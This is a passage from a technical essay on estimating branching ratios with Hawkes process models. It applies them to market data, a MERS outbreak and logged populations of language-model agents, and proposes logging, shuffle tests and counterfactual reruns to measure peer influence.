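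To test the explanation, Hardiman and colleagues simulated markets in which n was always 1 and only the speed of the fastest reactions changed over the years. They then applied the earlier method, with an exponential kernel and 30-minute windows, and got estimates below 1 that rose steadily from 1998, much like the published ones. Faster trading alone could therefore have produced the published rise. Because the simulation assumed that n was 1, it is not evidence that n was 1 in real markets.

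A two-month record has a different weakness because the background rate has much more time to change. Hardiman and colleagues corrected for the average daily pattern of trading, but that doesn't remove the difference between a quiet week and a busy one. In a reply, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) fitted a Hawkes process to simulated events that arrived independently, at a rate that shifted from one level to another. No event triggered any other, so the true n was 0, yet the fitted n was close to 1.

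A simple estimator shows why. In a stationary Hawkes process, meaning one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time, the variance of the number of events in long blocks of time is about 1/(1−n)² times the mean. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, studies an estimator based on this relation:

$$\hat n = 1-\sqrt{\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{variance}}}.$$

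Suppose that events occur independently, and that half of all hours are quiet, with 100 events expected in each, and half are busy, with 300. The mean count is 200. The variance is 200 from chance within each hour plus 10,000 from the difference between quiet and busy hours. The estimator gives n = 0.86, although no event triggered another. With ten times as many events in the same pattern, the estimate would exceed 0.95, even further from the true value of zero.

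In their reply, Filimonov and Sornette gave other reasons to doubt the power-law fits. The longest gap between price changes was more than ten times the 99th percentile of the gaps, compared with about three times in data simulated from a Hawkes process. Adding a few such gaps to simulated data raised the estimate of n when the kernel was a power law. The estimate also depended on how researchers modified the kernel at very short delays, where a pure power law would go to infinity. Filimonov and Sornette concluded that the claim of constant criticality "cannot be supported" and kept their estimates of 0.7 to 0.8 for n.

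Those values are still open to the objection about slow reactions, because a bias in one method does not remove a bias in the other. As Sornette describes it, later work by Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) let the background rate follow a flexible curve and used a statistical criterion to choose how flexible the curve should be. According to its title, the paper rejects criticality. But a change in the background rate and a change in triggering can produce the same total rate, so a curve flexible enough to follow every burst will include real feedback in the background rate.

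### Episodes in which n exceeds 1

Each of these fits assumed that n was constant within the record or window and was at most 1. Sornette considers the case where n rises above 1 for a while and then drops back, as in an epidemic wave. With an exponential kernel, the average rate grows exponentially while n is above 1, with a growth rate that approaches β(n−1), but the number of events in any finite period stays finite. A record of limited length can therefore contain a stretch with n above 1. This contradicts Hardiman and colleagues, who had written that a process with n above 1 explodes in finite time.

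Sornette's main simulation lasts 40 memory times. The branching ratio is 0.65 except during one episode of eight memory times, when it is 1.35. On average, the event rate at the end of the episode is about 32 times the rate at the start. He fitted a model with a constant branching ratio to 300 such records and got a median estimate of 0.96. In 86% of the records, the fit could not rule out a ratio of 1 or more. An analyst would conclude that the system was always near criticality, when it was well below that level most of the time and well above it during the episode.

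In these records, n averaged only 0.79 over time. The estimate was higher because a constant-n fit gives weight to events rather than to time, and a large share of the events occurred during or soon after the episode. Triggered events made up 92% of the total, which matches neither figure because the triggered share equals n only in a stationary record. That share can never exceed 100%, so an analyst who uses it to measure n can never find an episode in which n is above 1. The update formula given earlier avoids this limit because it divides expected children by parents, and that ratio can exceed 1.

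Sornette's own method lets n take one value before an episode, another during it and a third afterwards. A computer search tries different start and end times and compares the fits using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Since a burst of outside events could look like strong triggering, he also lets the background rate have an episode of its own. The best fit is then selected from four explanations: no episode, a change in n, a change in the background rate, or both.

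He tested this on 200 simulated records of each type. When the outside rate rose fivefold for eight memory times and n stayed at 0.65, the method wrongly reported an episode with n above 1 in 0.5% of records. A version without the option of choosing an outside episode made the same error in 2.5%. Including that option also lowered detection of real episodes with n above 1 from 78% to 71%. In 12.5% of the records with a real episode, the method misclassified it as an outside surge.

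The usual alternative is to let both n and the background vary smoothly, but then the analyst must decide in advance how fast each can change. One setting found 94% of real episodes but also reported an episode in 34% of the records with only an outside surge. Another setting let the background change faster, so it absorbed the burst, and detection fell to 49%.

These results come from data simulated with the exponential kernel that the method assumes, so they show how the method performs under favourable conditions. Sornette has not shown that markets went through such episodes. He describes the published values near 1 as candidates for reanalysis.

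### What long memory hides

Long delays create a problem that better modelling of the background cannot solve. If an event triggers another long afterwards, the second event looks like a background event. In the paper on long memory, Herrera-Marín proves how much this limits any estimator. Suppose the share of triggered events that arrive after a delay of more than t falls in proportion to t<sup>−γ</sup>, where γ is between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the error in n then shrinks no faster than

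$$T^{-\gamma/(2\gamma+1)}$$

as the record length T grows. With short memory, the error typically shrinks as T<sup>−1/2</sup>, so halving it takes a record four times as long. For delays beyond about 1,000 seconds, Hardiman and colleagues estimated a decay that corresponds to γ of about 0.45. Halving the worst-case error would then take a record about 19 times as long.

A more flexible kernel does not remove the limit. Researchers often build a kernel from several exponentials, some fast and some slow. Herrera-Marín finds that with enough exponentials, moving events between the slowest ones and the background barely changes how well the model fits the data. So the model may describe the timing of events very well and still give a poor estimate of n.

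Another limit applies as n approaches 1, where the size of a cascade depends on the distance 1−n. The values 0.998 and 0.999 are almost equal, but they imply average cascades of 500 and 1,000 events. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality*, shows that the information about this distance, in relative terms, depends on

$$N(1-n)^2,$$

where N is the number of events. A value near 1 means that the data do not resolve the distance. A million events with a fitted n of 0.999 give exactly 1. A record of 600 events with a fitted n of 0.95, which would be the size of the library example, gives only 1.5.

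More events do not always improve the estimate of n, because n may be closer to 1 in longer records. Herrera-Marín studies a sequence of such records with long memory, in which the number of events grows without limit but the information about 1−n stays the same. The proof covers processes that began with no earlier events, either at the start of the record or before it by a time proportional to the record's length. Whether the result also holds for a stationary process with an unobserved past is an open question.

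The background rate μ is easier to estimate in the same setting, provided the kernel's shape is known. Even a process close to n = 1 has quiet stretches in which triggering has almost died out, and most events that still arrive then are background events. An analyst still can't reliably find n from μ/Λ = 1−n, because near n = 1 the observed average rate varies so much from one record to another that it is a poor estimate of the true average rate Λ.

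### When a record can identify n

The number of events needed to detect an episode above 1 depends on how far above 1 it goes. Let E be the number of exposed parents, which means the events during the episode, each counted according to the fraction of its expected children that would arrive before the record ends. Sornette finds that the chance of detection depends on a single quantity,

$$\xi=(n-1)\sqrt{\frac{E}{n}}.$$

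If the analyst could see which event triggered which, ξ would be the expected distance of the estimate from 1 in standard errors. Because parents have to be inferred, the real distance is about 0.73ξ. Detection at the usual 5% level becomes an even bet when 0.73ξ = 1.645, which gives these requirements:

| n during the episode | Exposed parents needed for a 50% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1.03 | about 6,000 |
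| 1.05 | about 2,000 |
| 1.10 | about 560 |
| 1.20 | about 150 |
| 1.35 | about 56 |

These figures are for an analyst who already knows when the episode began and ended. Even with that knowledge, the analyst would miss a weak episode in most records, so failing to detect one is not evidence that n stayed below 1.

Even with enough events, an analyst cannot separate outside events from triggered ones using the record alone if the background changes as fast as triggering acts. The two kinds of event differ only in their delays, so the analyst can tell them apart when an outside surge lasts for several memory times. If the surge rises and falls within about one memory time, as it might when an announcement reaches everyone at once, either explanation can fit the record. The analyst then needs other evidence, such as the time of the announcement and a list of who received it.

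The memory time matters as well. When Sornette fixed it at twice its true value, the method without an outside alternative mistook 34% of outside surges for episodes with n above 1, compared with 4% when the memory time was correct. Estimating the memory time from the data brought that rate back to 4%, but the method then detected only 65% of real episodes, down from 79%. The size of n also became uncertain. In one simulated record, each event triggered an average of 1.28 others during the episode, with a memory time of 1. The fit gave n = 1.71 with a memory time of about 2.6. Both pairs imply the same growth rate, β(n−1) = 0.28, and that rate is mostly what can be estimated from a short record. Such a record can therefore be enough to tell whether n exceeded 1 without being enough to tell by how much.

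Sornette's one application to real data nearly meets these conditions. In 2015, a single traveller brought the respiratory disease MERS to South Korea, so there was only one outside event. An independent study had estimated that people developed symptoms an average of 12.6 days after the person who infected them. Fitting a constant n to 135 cases gave 1.77, which suggests the outbreak was still growing. When n could change, the estimates were 27.5 for the first patient, 3.9 for people who fell ill from 17 to 27 May, and 0.05 for those who fell ill later.

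The parent probabilities can be checked against 98 cases in which contact tracers recorded who infected whom. The tracers linked 26 infections to the first patient, close to the estimate of 27.5. For people infected by the first patient or by the middle group, the method put 87% and 94% of the probability on the right group. For the five people known to have caught the disease from the last group, it put only 17% on that group and most of the rest on the more infectious middle group. The estimate of 0.05 is therefore too low. The traced cases alone imply at least 0.10, still far below 1.

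## Fitting a branching ratio to the records of agent populations

Contact tracers in the MERS outbreak listed which infection led to which, but nobody keeps such a list for trades. A company that runs its own agents can keep one for their actions, because every message an agent reads passes through software the company controls. These logs remove much of the guesswork about which events could have triggered which. They don't show how many agents would have acted without any contact, and the estimate of n depends mostly on that number.

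### Two estimates from the same 600 switches

Suppose that on an ordinary day one of the library company's agents switches from A to B every two minutes, for reasons specific to its project. In the 40 minutes after the advisory, that rate would produce 20 routine switches. An analyst who holds the background rate at its ordinary level must treat the other 580 switches as triggered. Dividing the triggered switches by all the switches that could have been parents gives

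$$n=\frac{580}{600}=1-\frac{20}{600}\approx 0.97.$$

The parent probabilities lead to the same conclusion. Switches arrived at 15 a minute and the assumed background rate is 0.5 a minute, so the probability that any given switch came from the background is only about 3%.

Now suppose that 450 agents would have switched if they had seen nothing of the others, a number the company can get by rerunning the episode with the agents kept apart. The calculation becomes

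$$n=1-\frac{450}{600}=0.25.$$

Both estimates use the same event times. On the first, each initial switch led to a cascade of 30 switches, and closing the channels between agents would have prevented nearly the whole move. On the second, the average cascade had 1.3 switches, and closing the channels would have prevented 150 switches.

The figure of 0.25 is the share of switches that depended on contact. Some of the 450 may have read a colleague's message first and switched a few minutes sooner because of it. A fit based on timing could reasonably count those switches as triggered, even though the agents would have made them anyway.

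### What the company should record

For each switch, the log must record when it happened, which agent made it, and everything the agent had read before acting, with the time each item entered its context (the text the model processes when it produces an output). The company should keep the same reading records for the 400 agents that stayed with library A. Without those records, it can't compare agents that saw a colleague switch with agents that did not. The log must also include the agents' wake-up schedules, any instructions from people, and the versions of the model, prompt and tools each agent was using.

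Some of these records are missing for Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026. It works like Reddit, except that people can only watch and only AI agents can post. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to outside services. Yee and Koh (2026) analysed an archive of 90,704 of these agents in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*. The agents used various base models, but the archive does not record which agent used which. If two agents post the same phrase, nobody can tell from the archive whether they share a model that tends to produce it.

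The archive has no record of human prompting either, so Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to infer it from posting rhythm. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, while a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Li treated a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and a ratio above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% fell in the autonomous range, 36.8% in the human range and the rest between them.

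The method is weak for accounts with few posts. Three posts give only two gaps, and an account that posts three times at completely random moments has about a 35% chance of scoring below 0.5. An autonomous agent can also look irregular if it posts several times during one wake-up, as it might during an exchange with other agents. The method would then misclassify peer feedback as human prompting. Li did find that irregular accounts had more promotional content and more owners with no Twitter followers, but these associations were small. With a log of human instructions, researchers wouldn't need to infer prompting from the timing of posts.

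Li also found that four accounts had produced 32% of all comments, with 12-second gaps that suggested coordination. Fitting a Hawkes model to the whole comment stream would probably give an estimate of strong triggering with a memory time of seconds, even though a script can post every 12 seconds without being triggered by other accounts. An analyst should therefore look for such accounts before fitting the model.

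Wake-up times matter because agents that wake together also act together. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, looked for a four-hour rhythm in Moltbook's first week and found hardly any. The result was 0.03 on a scale from 0 (no common rhythm) to 1 (perfect synchrony). Agents may still have kept regular schedules that started at different times, so the result does not contradict Li's. Eziz could not check this because the archive does not record when each agent woke.

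*Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the schedule affects how much agents do as well as when they do it. The researchers used language-model agents to imitate people in two collections of real email, one from the energy company Enron and one from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. When they woke all the agents at fixed intervals, the agents sent far too many messages. Miao and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness inclines a model to reply whenever someone asks it whether it wants to.

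They then compared four ways of timing the wake-ups. The best was a Hawkes process whose background rate followed the hours of the week. Compared with the fixed schedule, it cut the error in the strength of the daily cycle from 0.58 to 0.15 and the error in the share of two-way links from 0.31 to 0.11. An operator who queries 1,000 agents on the hour may therefore see bursts of replies that would be smaller and more spread out under another schedule.

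The log should also show when it was not recording. Li reports that a security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours and treats the restart as a natural experiment. Agents needed new credentials, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that accounts under human control came back first. Eziz found a gap of 41.7 hours in the archive's comments, from 31 January to 2 February, but the archive contains 38,166 posts from the same period. The two papers date the return of activity differently, so they may not describe the same interruption. If they do, agents were still posting during what Li treats as a shutdown, and the restart is much weaker evidence. Eziz thinks the pattern fits a failure to collect comments, but cannot rule out a real lull without a record of when the platform was running.

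### Reply links as parents

Reply links are the simplest way to assign a parent, since each comment on Moltbook includes the identifier of the post or comment it answers. Eziz used them to rebuild 34,730 discussions containing 223,317 comments from the first week. On average, a post with at least one comment received 5.57 direct replies, a comment on a post received 0.153, and a reply to such a comment received 0.008.

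The value of n from these numbers depends heavily on which events count as parents. If posts and comments both count, there are 223,317 children and 258,047 parents, which gives n = 0.87. Including the posts that nobody answered lowers n to 0.65. If the analyst treats each post as an outside event and counts only the comments that each comment triggers, n is 0.13. This last value is closest to what the library company wants to know, because agents that answer the same post may have had no effect on one another, like agents that read the same advisory.

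Eziz also measured how fast the share of discussions reaching a given depth falls with each further level. The slope was 0.154, which looks like a branching ratio, but Eziz calls it "not a directly identified branching ratio". The caution is right, because a process with one branching ratio would average roughly the same number of replies per comment at each level below the post, and here the average falls from 0.153 to 0.008. The slope predicts an average discussion size of 6.6 comments, close to the observed 6.43, but this is a weak check because most comments are direct replies to the post.

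Discussions remained shallow later in the year. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 agents up to early October. Among discussions with at least 25 comments, depth grew roughly as the number of comments to the power 0.1 and width as the power 1.1. In a branching process at n = 1, both would grow as the power 0.5. The product of depth and width grows roughly in proportion to size in both cases, so an analyst who checked only the product could wrongly conclude that the discussions were near-critical. The analysis of depth leaves out discussions with 100 or more comments. These are 0.49% of posts but contain about 62% of comments, so the largest cascades could have a different shape.

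The bigger limitation for the library company is that reply links record conversation rather than library switches. An agent can read a colleague's message and switch libraries without replying, or it can reply to disagree. A population could therefore have a low branching ratio for replies and a high one for switches.

### Reading logs and timing as evidence of parents

A log of what each agent reads can capture influence even when the agent doesn't reply. *HawkesLLM* (Deng, Ye and Xie, 2026) presents a simulation system in which a Hawkes process selects a few earlier texts for each agent to read, and the prompt lists them with their weights. Every text that could have influenced the agent through its prompt is therefore known. The model also lets influence differ between pairs of agents, so a table of branching ratios replaces the single n. The largest eigenvalue of that table determines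 whether cascades die out. The library company could use such a table if its login team reacts strongly to its own members and hardly at all to other teams.

We can use the log to rule out parents with certainty. If an agent had read nothing about other agents' switches, directly or through an intermediary, none of those switches caused its own. If this is true of 200 of the 600 agents, at most 400 switches were triggered by other switches, so n is at most 0.67. This excludes the estimate of 0.97 without any assumption about timing.

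The log can't provide a similar lower limit, because the other 400 agents might all have switched because of the advisory. An agent also may not have used every message in its context. Deng and colleagues keep their prompts short partly because earlier research found that language models do not reliably use everything in a long context. When an agent has read three colleagues' messages as well as the advisory, the analyst still has to divide the credit among four possible causes. The formula for parent probabilities can do this, with the candidates limited to messages the agent had read and each delay measured from the moment of reading, but the result still only describes how plausible the delays are.

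Without logs of what each agent read, an analyst can infer influence only from the timing and similarity of posts. Yee and Koh used both to find cascades in the Moltbook archive. They grouped posts that shared a phrase of two to five words, treated the earliest as the source and ordered the rest by time. This produced 10,323 cascades with 8.6 million adoptions. They acknowledge that the method misses agents that adopt an idea in different words. The opposite error, counting adoptions that did not occur, may be more serious among agents on similar models, since many could produce the same phrase without having seen it on the site. Moltbook also gives its agents an instruction file that suggests what to post, which is another shared source of similar wording.

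### How a common input looks like a chain

Copies of one agent tend to take similar amounts of time to respond, because each has to read the advisory, check its project, edit the code and run the tests, using the same tools at about the same speed. If the advisory reaches all of them at once, their switches will bunch together some time later. Nearly every switch in the bunch has others shortly before and after it, which a fit with a constant background counts as triggering.

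The memory time from such a fit mainly reflects how widely the agents' response times vary, even if it looks realistic. It can also combine different kinds of activity. Among Moltbook comments that got a reply, half of the replies arrived within 4.55 seconds. The median was 4.5 seconds in the social and casual communities and 104 seconds in the technical ones. Eziz's fitted timing model put the overall median at 40 seconds, so it described neither group. Sornette's simulations showed that a wrong memory time can make an outside surge look like an episode with n above 1.

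In *Detecting Social Influence in Event Cascades by Comparing Discriminative Rankers*, Soni, Ramirez and Eisenstein (2018) measured how often a test based on a Hawkes model detects influence where there is none. They simulated cascades on a real social network and compared fits with and without influence between neighbours. In some settings with missing events or the wrong time kernel, the test detected influence in nearly every cascade that had none.

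Their alternative predicts which member will act next, but not when. They train one model on each member's own characteristics and past activity, and another on the same data plus which of the member's neighbours have acted. If the second model predicts new events better, that is evidence of influence. This approach suits a common input, because an advisory that makes every agent more likely to switch does not change which agent is most likely to switch next. Shared exposure can still be mistaken for influence, for example if agents in the same channel receive the advisory at the same moment.

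### Measuring the background and randomising delivery

Letting the background rate rise after the advisory is one way to correct for this, but the fit can then count real feedback as background, as it can in markets. If agents respond to a colleague's message about as quickly as to the advisory, the 600 switches are consistent with 20 background switches, 600, or almost any number between.

Unlike market researchers, the company can measure the background separately. It can run agents in isolation and record how many switch after reading the advisory and how long each takes. Combined with the logged delivery times, these results give the number of switches expected in each minute if the agents had no contact. The analyst can use that curve as the background in the Hawkes model, so that triggering has to explain only the excess. Fixing the background this way prevents the fit from raising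 it to account for a burst that feedback produced.

A good fit to the overall rhythm doesn't show that the background rate is right. In the Hawkes process that Miao and colleagues used, an agent's own recent activity raised its rate of waking, but other agents' activity did not. The process still reproduced the email rhythms best of the four methods, even though the agents read and answered each other's messages once awake.

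Randomising the delivery times keeps the advisory itself from causing a burst of switches. If the company sent it to its 1,000 agents at random moments over ten hours, then without feedback the 450 switches would be spread over that period at about 45 an hour. Agents still waiting for the advisory would also go on switching at the ordinary rate. If waiting agents whose colleagues had switched began to switch more often than other waiting agents, the advisory could not be the direct cause. A colleague might have passed on its contents, but that would also count as peer feedback.

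The company would not want to delay a real security warning by ten hours, so it should run the experiment on a test copy of the population. The result may differ from the original episode, because a colleague could have more influence on an agent that has just read an alarming advisory than on one that has heard nothing about it.

### The shuffle test

Anagnostopoulos, Kumar and Mahdian (2008), in *Influence and Correlation in Social Networks*, devised a test that needs only the network and the time at which each member first acted. At each step, they count how many of a member's friends have already acted, a number they call a, and whether the member acts next. They then fit

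$$\ln\frac{p(a)}{1-p(a)}=\alpha\ln(a+1)+\beta,$$

where p(a) is the chance of acting with a active friends. The coefficient α measures how strongly that chance rises with the number of active friends. It can be large without any influence, because friends tend to be alike.

The analyst then shuffles the times at random among the members that acted, keeping the network and the list of those members unchanged, fits α again, and repeats this many times. Without influence, it should not matter which member acted at which time, so the original α should be similar to the shuffled values. If members tended to act soon after members they were linked to, shuffling breaks that pattern and α changes. For example, if the 600 switches were spread evenly over 40 minutes, two linked agents with unrelated times would switch about 13 minutes apart on average. If linked pairs typically switched two minutes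 apart, that would suggest influence, or something else that coordinated their timing.

Anagnostopoulos and colleagues simulated actions on a network from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the test identified the source of the correlation in nearly all cases. They then applied it to the tags that Flickr users gave their photographs. Friends used similar tags, but the test found no evidence that influence caused the similarity. *Distinguishing between Personal Preferences and Social Influence in Online Activity Feeds* (2016) notes that Anagnostopoulos and colleagues still found individual examples of influence in the data, and that their method could not estimate influence on individual users. A negative result therefore applies to the general pattern and does not rule out influence within small groups. Soni and colleagues found that the shuffle test missed real influence more often than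 their own method did.

The test assumes that, without influence, the times at which agents acted are independent draws from one distribution. Linked agents may share a tendency to act, but not a tendency to act at the same time. The assumption fails if each project channel wakes its members together, because linked agents will then switch together even if they ignore one another, and the test will falsely detect influence. One remedy is to shuffle times only among agents with the same schedule and the same delivery time. Another is to randomise delivery, which makes the assumption close to true by design, as long as the agents have similar response times.

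The shuffle test can also never find influence when every agent sees every switch in one shared channel. All undecided agents then have the same number of active friends at any moment, so shuffling the times leaves every count unchanged, and α stays exactly the same however strongly the agents follow one another. If a company's agents all post to one channel, an unchanged α is therefore not evidence that they don't influence one another.

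### Measuring n by experiment

The company can avoid timing altogether by measuring how agents respond to a colleague's switch. Let R be the average number of undecided agents that read about one switch, where undecided means that they have not switched yet. Let Δp be the rise in each one's chance of switching after a single exposure. Then

$$n=R\,\Delta p.$$

If five undecided agents read about each switch, and each reading adds five percentage points to that agent's chance of switching, the branching ratio n is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. Of 600 switches, 150 would then be triggered by other switches, which matches the number that depended on contact in the earlier calculation.

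The company gets R from the reading log. To estimate Δp, it gives isolated agents the advisory and sends a randomly chosen half of them a message saying that a colleague has switched. The others should get a message of similar length about something else, so that the groups differ only in what the message reports. Measuring a small Δp takes many runs. With 1,000 runs in each group and a switching rate near one half, the margin of error on a five-point rise is about 4.4 points, so n could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.47. With 10,000 runs in each group, the range narrows to between 0.18 and 0.32.

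The branching ratio n falls during an episode because fewer agents are left to persuade. Suppose seven agents read about each switch. At the start all seven are undecided, so n is 0.35. After 600 switches only 40% of the population is undecided, and n has fallen to 0.14. The average over the episode is close to 0.25. A company that measured n late in the episode would underestimate how quickly the next episode could begin.

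Δp also depends on the decision. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve models on nine tasks, following Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give a wrong answer. Six models that could reliably solve the tasks alone went along with the group 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for Asch's human subjects. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. A Δp estimated from clear advisories would therefore probably be too low for an advisory whose relevance is hard to judge, so the company should use the text from the episode it is investigating.

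### When agents need several exposures

The formula treats every exposure as equally effective. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how acceptance of a claim depends on the number of exposures. They gave a model a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim, and read the probability of acceptance from the model's output scores. As they raised the number of peers from zero to ten, the probability followed an S-shaped curve. It changed little with the first few peers, then rose steeply and levelled off.

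The number of peers at which the probability of acceptance rose varied greatly. For one plausible claim, the probability reached one half at 3 peers when the peers were experts and at 9.4 when they were unreliable. Agents with a credulous persona accepted claims after hearing of a single peer, while agents with a hardened persona never accepted them.

The standard persona in these experiments described the model as tending to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do. This is close to a threshold rule, so it may have produced some of the S shape. The models were also small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. But *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found a similar shape in a different experiment, where agents running on the same model chose between two opinions. For every model tested, the probability of switching followed the same S-shaped curve, apart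 from differences in steepness and midpoint.

With a curve like this, n changes during the episode. Suppose the first message about a colleague's switch raises an agent's chance of switching by one percentage point, and the third raises it by 30. If five undecided agents read each message, n is about 0.05 when most of them have seen no earlier messages and about 1.5 when most have seen two. An experimenter who sent each agent only one message would conclude that peer feedback hardly matters. But the population could still pass the point where each switch triggers more than one other on average, even if the agents themselves stayed the same.

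The same curve can also lead to different outcomes in different networks. Banerjee and Moghaddas placed 30 agents in two kinds of network with the same average number of neighbours, one clustered, so that an agent's neighbours tended to be neighbours of each other, and one with mostly random links. On average, the claim reached 67% of agents in the clustered network and 43% in the random one. R and the response curve were the same in both, so R × Δp could not have predicted the difference. Clustering helped because the agents needed repeated exposure to the claim, and it made several neighbours of the same agent likely to accept it.

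When a claim was moderately plausible, repeated runs under identical conditions tended to end with either most agents accepting it or few accepting it. So even if the company had measured n perfectly in one episode, that value would be a poor predictor of the next episode.

Yee and Koh report a different pattern on Moltbook, where the effect of further exposures appeared to diminish. Their model for the log-odds of adopting a phrase after k exposures is

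$$-4.88+0.328k-0.0074k^2.$$

The negative last term is their evidence for diminishing returns, but it applies to the log-odds of adoption, not the probability. If k is a plain count of exposures, the first exposure raises the probability of adoption by 0.3 percentage points and the tenth by 1.4. The increments keep growing until about the thirteenth exposure, so the result is compatible with agents that need several exposures before they adopt.

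A second analysis in the same study found that each further exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. The two results are hard to reconcile if both describe the effect of exposure. One likely reason for the second result is that agents inclined to use a phrase do so early, leaving the reluctant ones to accumulate exposures. Randomly assigning exposures prevents this sorting, which is a strong reason to measure the response by experiment.

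The library company should therefore test agents with zero, one, two and more messages, written by the kinds of colleague they normally hear from. It can then simulate the population, using the measured curve and the logged network instead of a single n. It needs to run the simulation many times, because an average of 50% adoption could mean that half the agents switch in every run or that all of them switch in half the runs.

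## Removing a cause and running the episode again

The library company can find out how many of its agents would have switched without contact by removing the contact and running the episode again. Unlike market researchers, who have to rely on simulated traders, it can rerun the agents themselves. It still has to distinguish the effect of removing a cause from chance variation, and to estimate how much each cause contributed when several overlap.

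### Removing high-frequency traders from a simulated market

After the flash crash of May 2010, many people suspected high-frequency traders, whose programs place and cancel orders in fractions of a second. *Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) tested this in a simulated market with 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones. The slow traders place orders at regular intervals. They either follow the price trend or bet on a return to the share's underlying value, and they tend to choose whichever has made more money. A fast trader acts only when the last price change exceeds its own threshold, and then buys or sells with equal probability. Each run lasts 1,200 one-minute sessions. A flash crash is defined as a fall of at least 5% that reverses within 30 minutes.

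The market averaged 8.8 flash crashes per run over 50 runs. When Jacob Leal and colleagues removed the fast traders, who were 1% of the population, it had none.

The crashes arose partly by chance. If five fast traders are active and each buys or sells on a coin toss, all five will sell about 3% of the time, whereas 50 will practically never all sell at once. A crash occurred when fast traders were concentrated on the selling side, slow traders were concentrated on the buying side, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices was wide. If a crash needs all of these conditions, removing any one would prevent it, so every crash could be blamed on any of them. Removing the fast traders therefore shows that they were necessary for crashes in this market, but not that they were the only cause.

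The result also depends on how long the model keeps fast traders' unfilled orders open. In the main runs, these orders expire after one session. When Jacob Leal and colleagues let them stand for 20 sessions, crashes fell from 8.8 to 1.0 per run, though the average crash lasted 24 minutes instead of 14. This one change reduced the number of crashes almost as much as removing the fast traders did.

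The same experiment could come out differently if the traders were built another way. In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018), high-frequency traders are mainly fast market makers, which offer to buy and to sell at the same time, so removing them would also remove offers that other traders rely on. In the simulated market of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a single large order is enough to cause a crash, without any contribution from the language-model traders that the study examines. A program sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, and the price falls 9.2% and recovers within minutes.

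The 9.2% fall follows almost directly from two assumptions. The program sells about 733 shares a second, and value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below the asset's true value of $100. The price therefore has to fall by about 733/80, or $9.17, before buying matches selling. If value traders bought twice as many shares per dollar of discount, the price would fall half as far.

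### What a company can rerun

The company can save each language-model agent's state (its context, memory, files, model version and settings) and start a copy from that point, so the analyst doesn't need a theory of how the agents decide. From states saved just before the advisory, the company can create many copies of the population of 1,000, none of which has any record of the original episode.

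The company also has to reset the agents' surroundings. If the maintainers of library A have since published a correction, an agent that searches the web during the rerun will find it. The company should record the results of searches, downloads and tests in the original episode and play them back in the rerun. If the provider has retired the model version, the company cannot rerun the same population.

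The company removes a message by masking it, which means the software leaves it out when assembling an agent's context. The mask has to operate while the episode runs. Deleting the message from a finished log isn't enough, because agents that read it may have repeated its contents to others.

A rerun should also deliver messages in the same groups as the original episode. In *Same Contacts, Different Rooms*, Gu, Cao and Zhu (2026) had six agents read one another's arguments about debate motions in meetings of three. They then rearranged the meetings without changing how often any two agents met. Regrouping the agents into different meetings of three typically moved average support for the motion by 2.6 percentage points. Merging some of the meetings into meetings of five moved it by 4.4 points, and support tended to shift towards the view most members already held. A company that replays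 messages one at a time may therefore get a different result if the original agents read them together.

Before removing anything, the company should rerun the complete episode several times. The original 60% is a single outcome, and the company is investigating it because it was unusually large. Suppose the complete reruns average 50%, and isolated agents switch 45% of the time. If the company compared the isolated agents with the original episode, it would attribute 15 points to peer feedback, even though 10 of them were luck.

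### What each removal answers

| What the company removes | Question the rerun answers |
|---|---|
| One agent | Did the move depend on this agent? |
| One message | Did this message start or enlarge the move? |
| All sight of other agents | How many agents would have switched on their own reading? |
| The advisory | Would the move have happened without the news? |
| The shared base model | Did the move depend on how this model reads the advisory? |

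Removing an agent also removes all its messages and its work on shared code. Masking one message leaves the agent in place, so the company can learn whether announcing a switch mattered apart from the switch itself.

The company can remove the advisory in two ways, with very different results. If it withholds the advisory and lets the agents interact live, hardly any of them switch, so colleagues have few switches to copy. This measures the advisory's total effect, including everything that spread because of it. The company can instead withhold the advisory but show each agent the messages its colleagues sent in the original episode, with the passages about the advisory removed. This measures the advisory's direct effect.

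Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) made this distinction in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, where they had a model generate fictional census records. They changed a person's sex in a record and regenerated the income, first with the other attributes fixed and then with the attributes between sex and income also free to change. The change in income varied more in the second case.

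An agent needs a base model, so the company has to replace the shared one rather than remove it. The substitutes may read the advisory differently, but they may also influence other agents differently. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, studied this kind of influence in a game with 24 agents and three meaningless labels. One agent at a time says a label, and another adds it to a memory of the last 20 labels it has heard. When all the agents ran on one model and began with empty memories, chance decided which label the group adopted. When the researchers mixed a strong, a medium and a weak model from the same family and gave each model its own starting label, the group most often adopted the strong model's label in all seven families tested.

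If the library company replaced half its agents with a weaker model, the remaining half might gain influence. The number of switches could then change even if both models read the advisory the same way. Running the substitutes in isolation avoids this problem.

### Why removing one agent changes little

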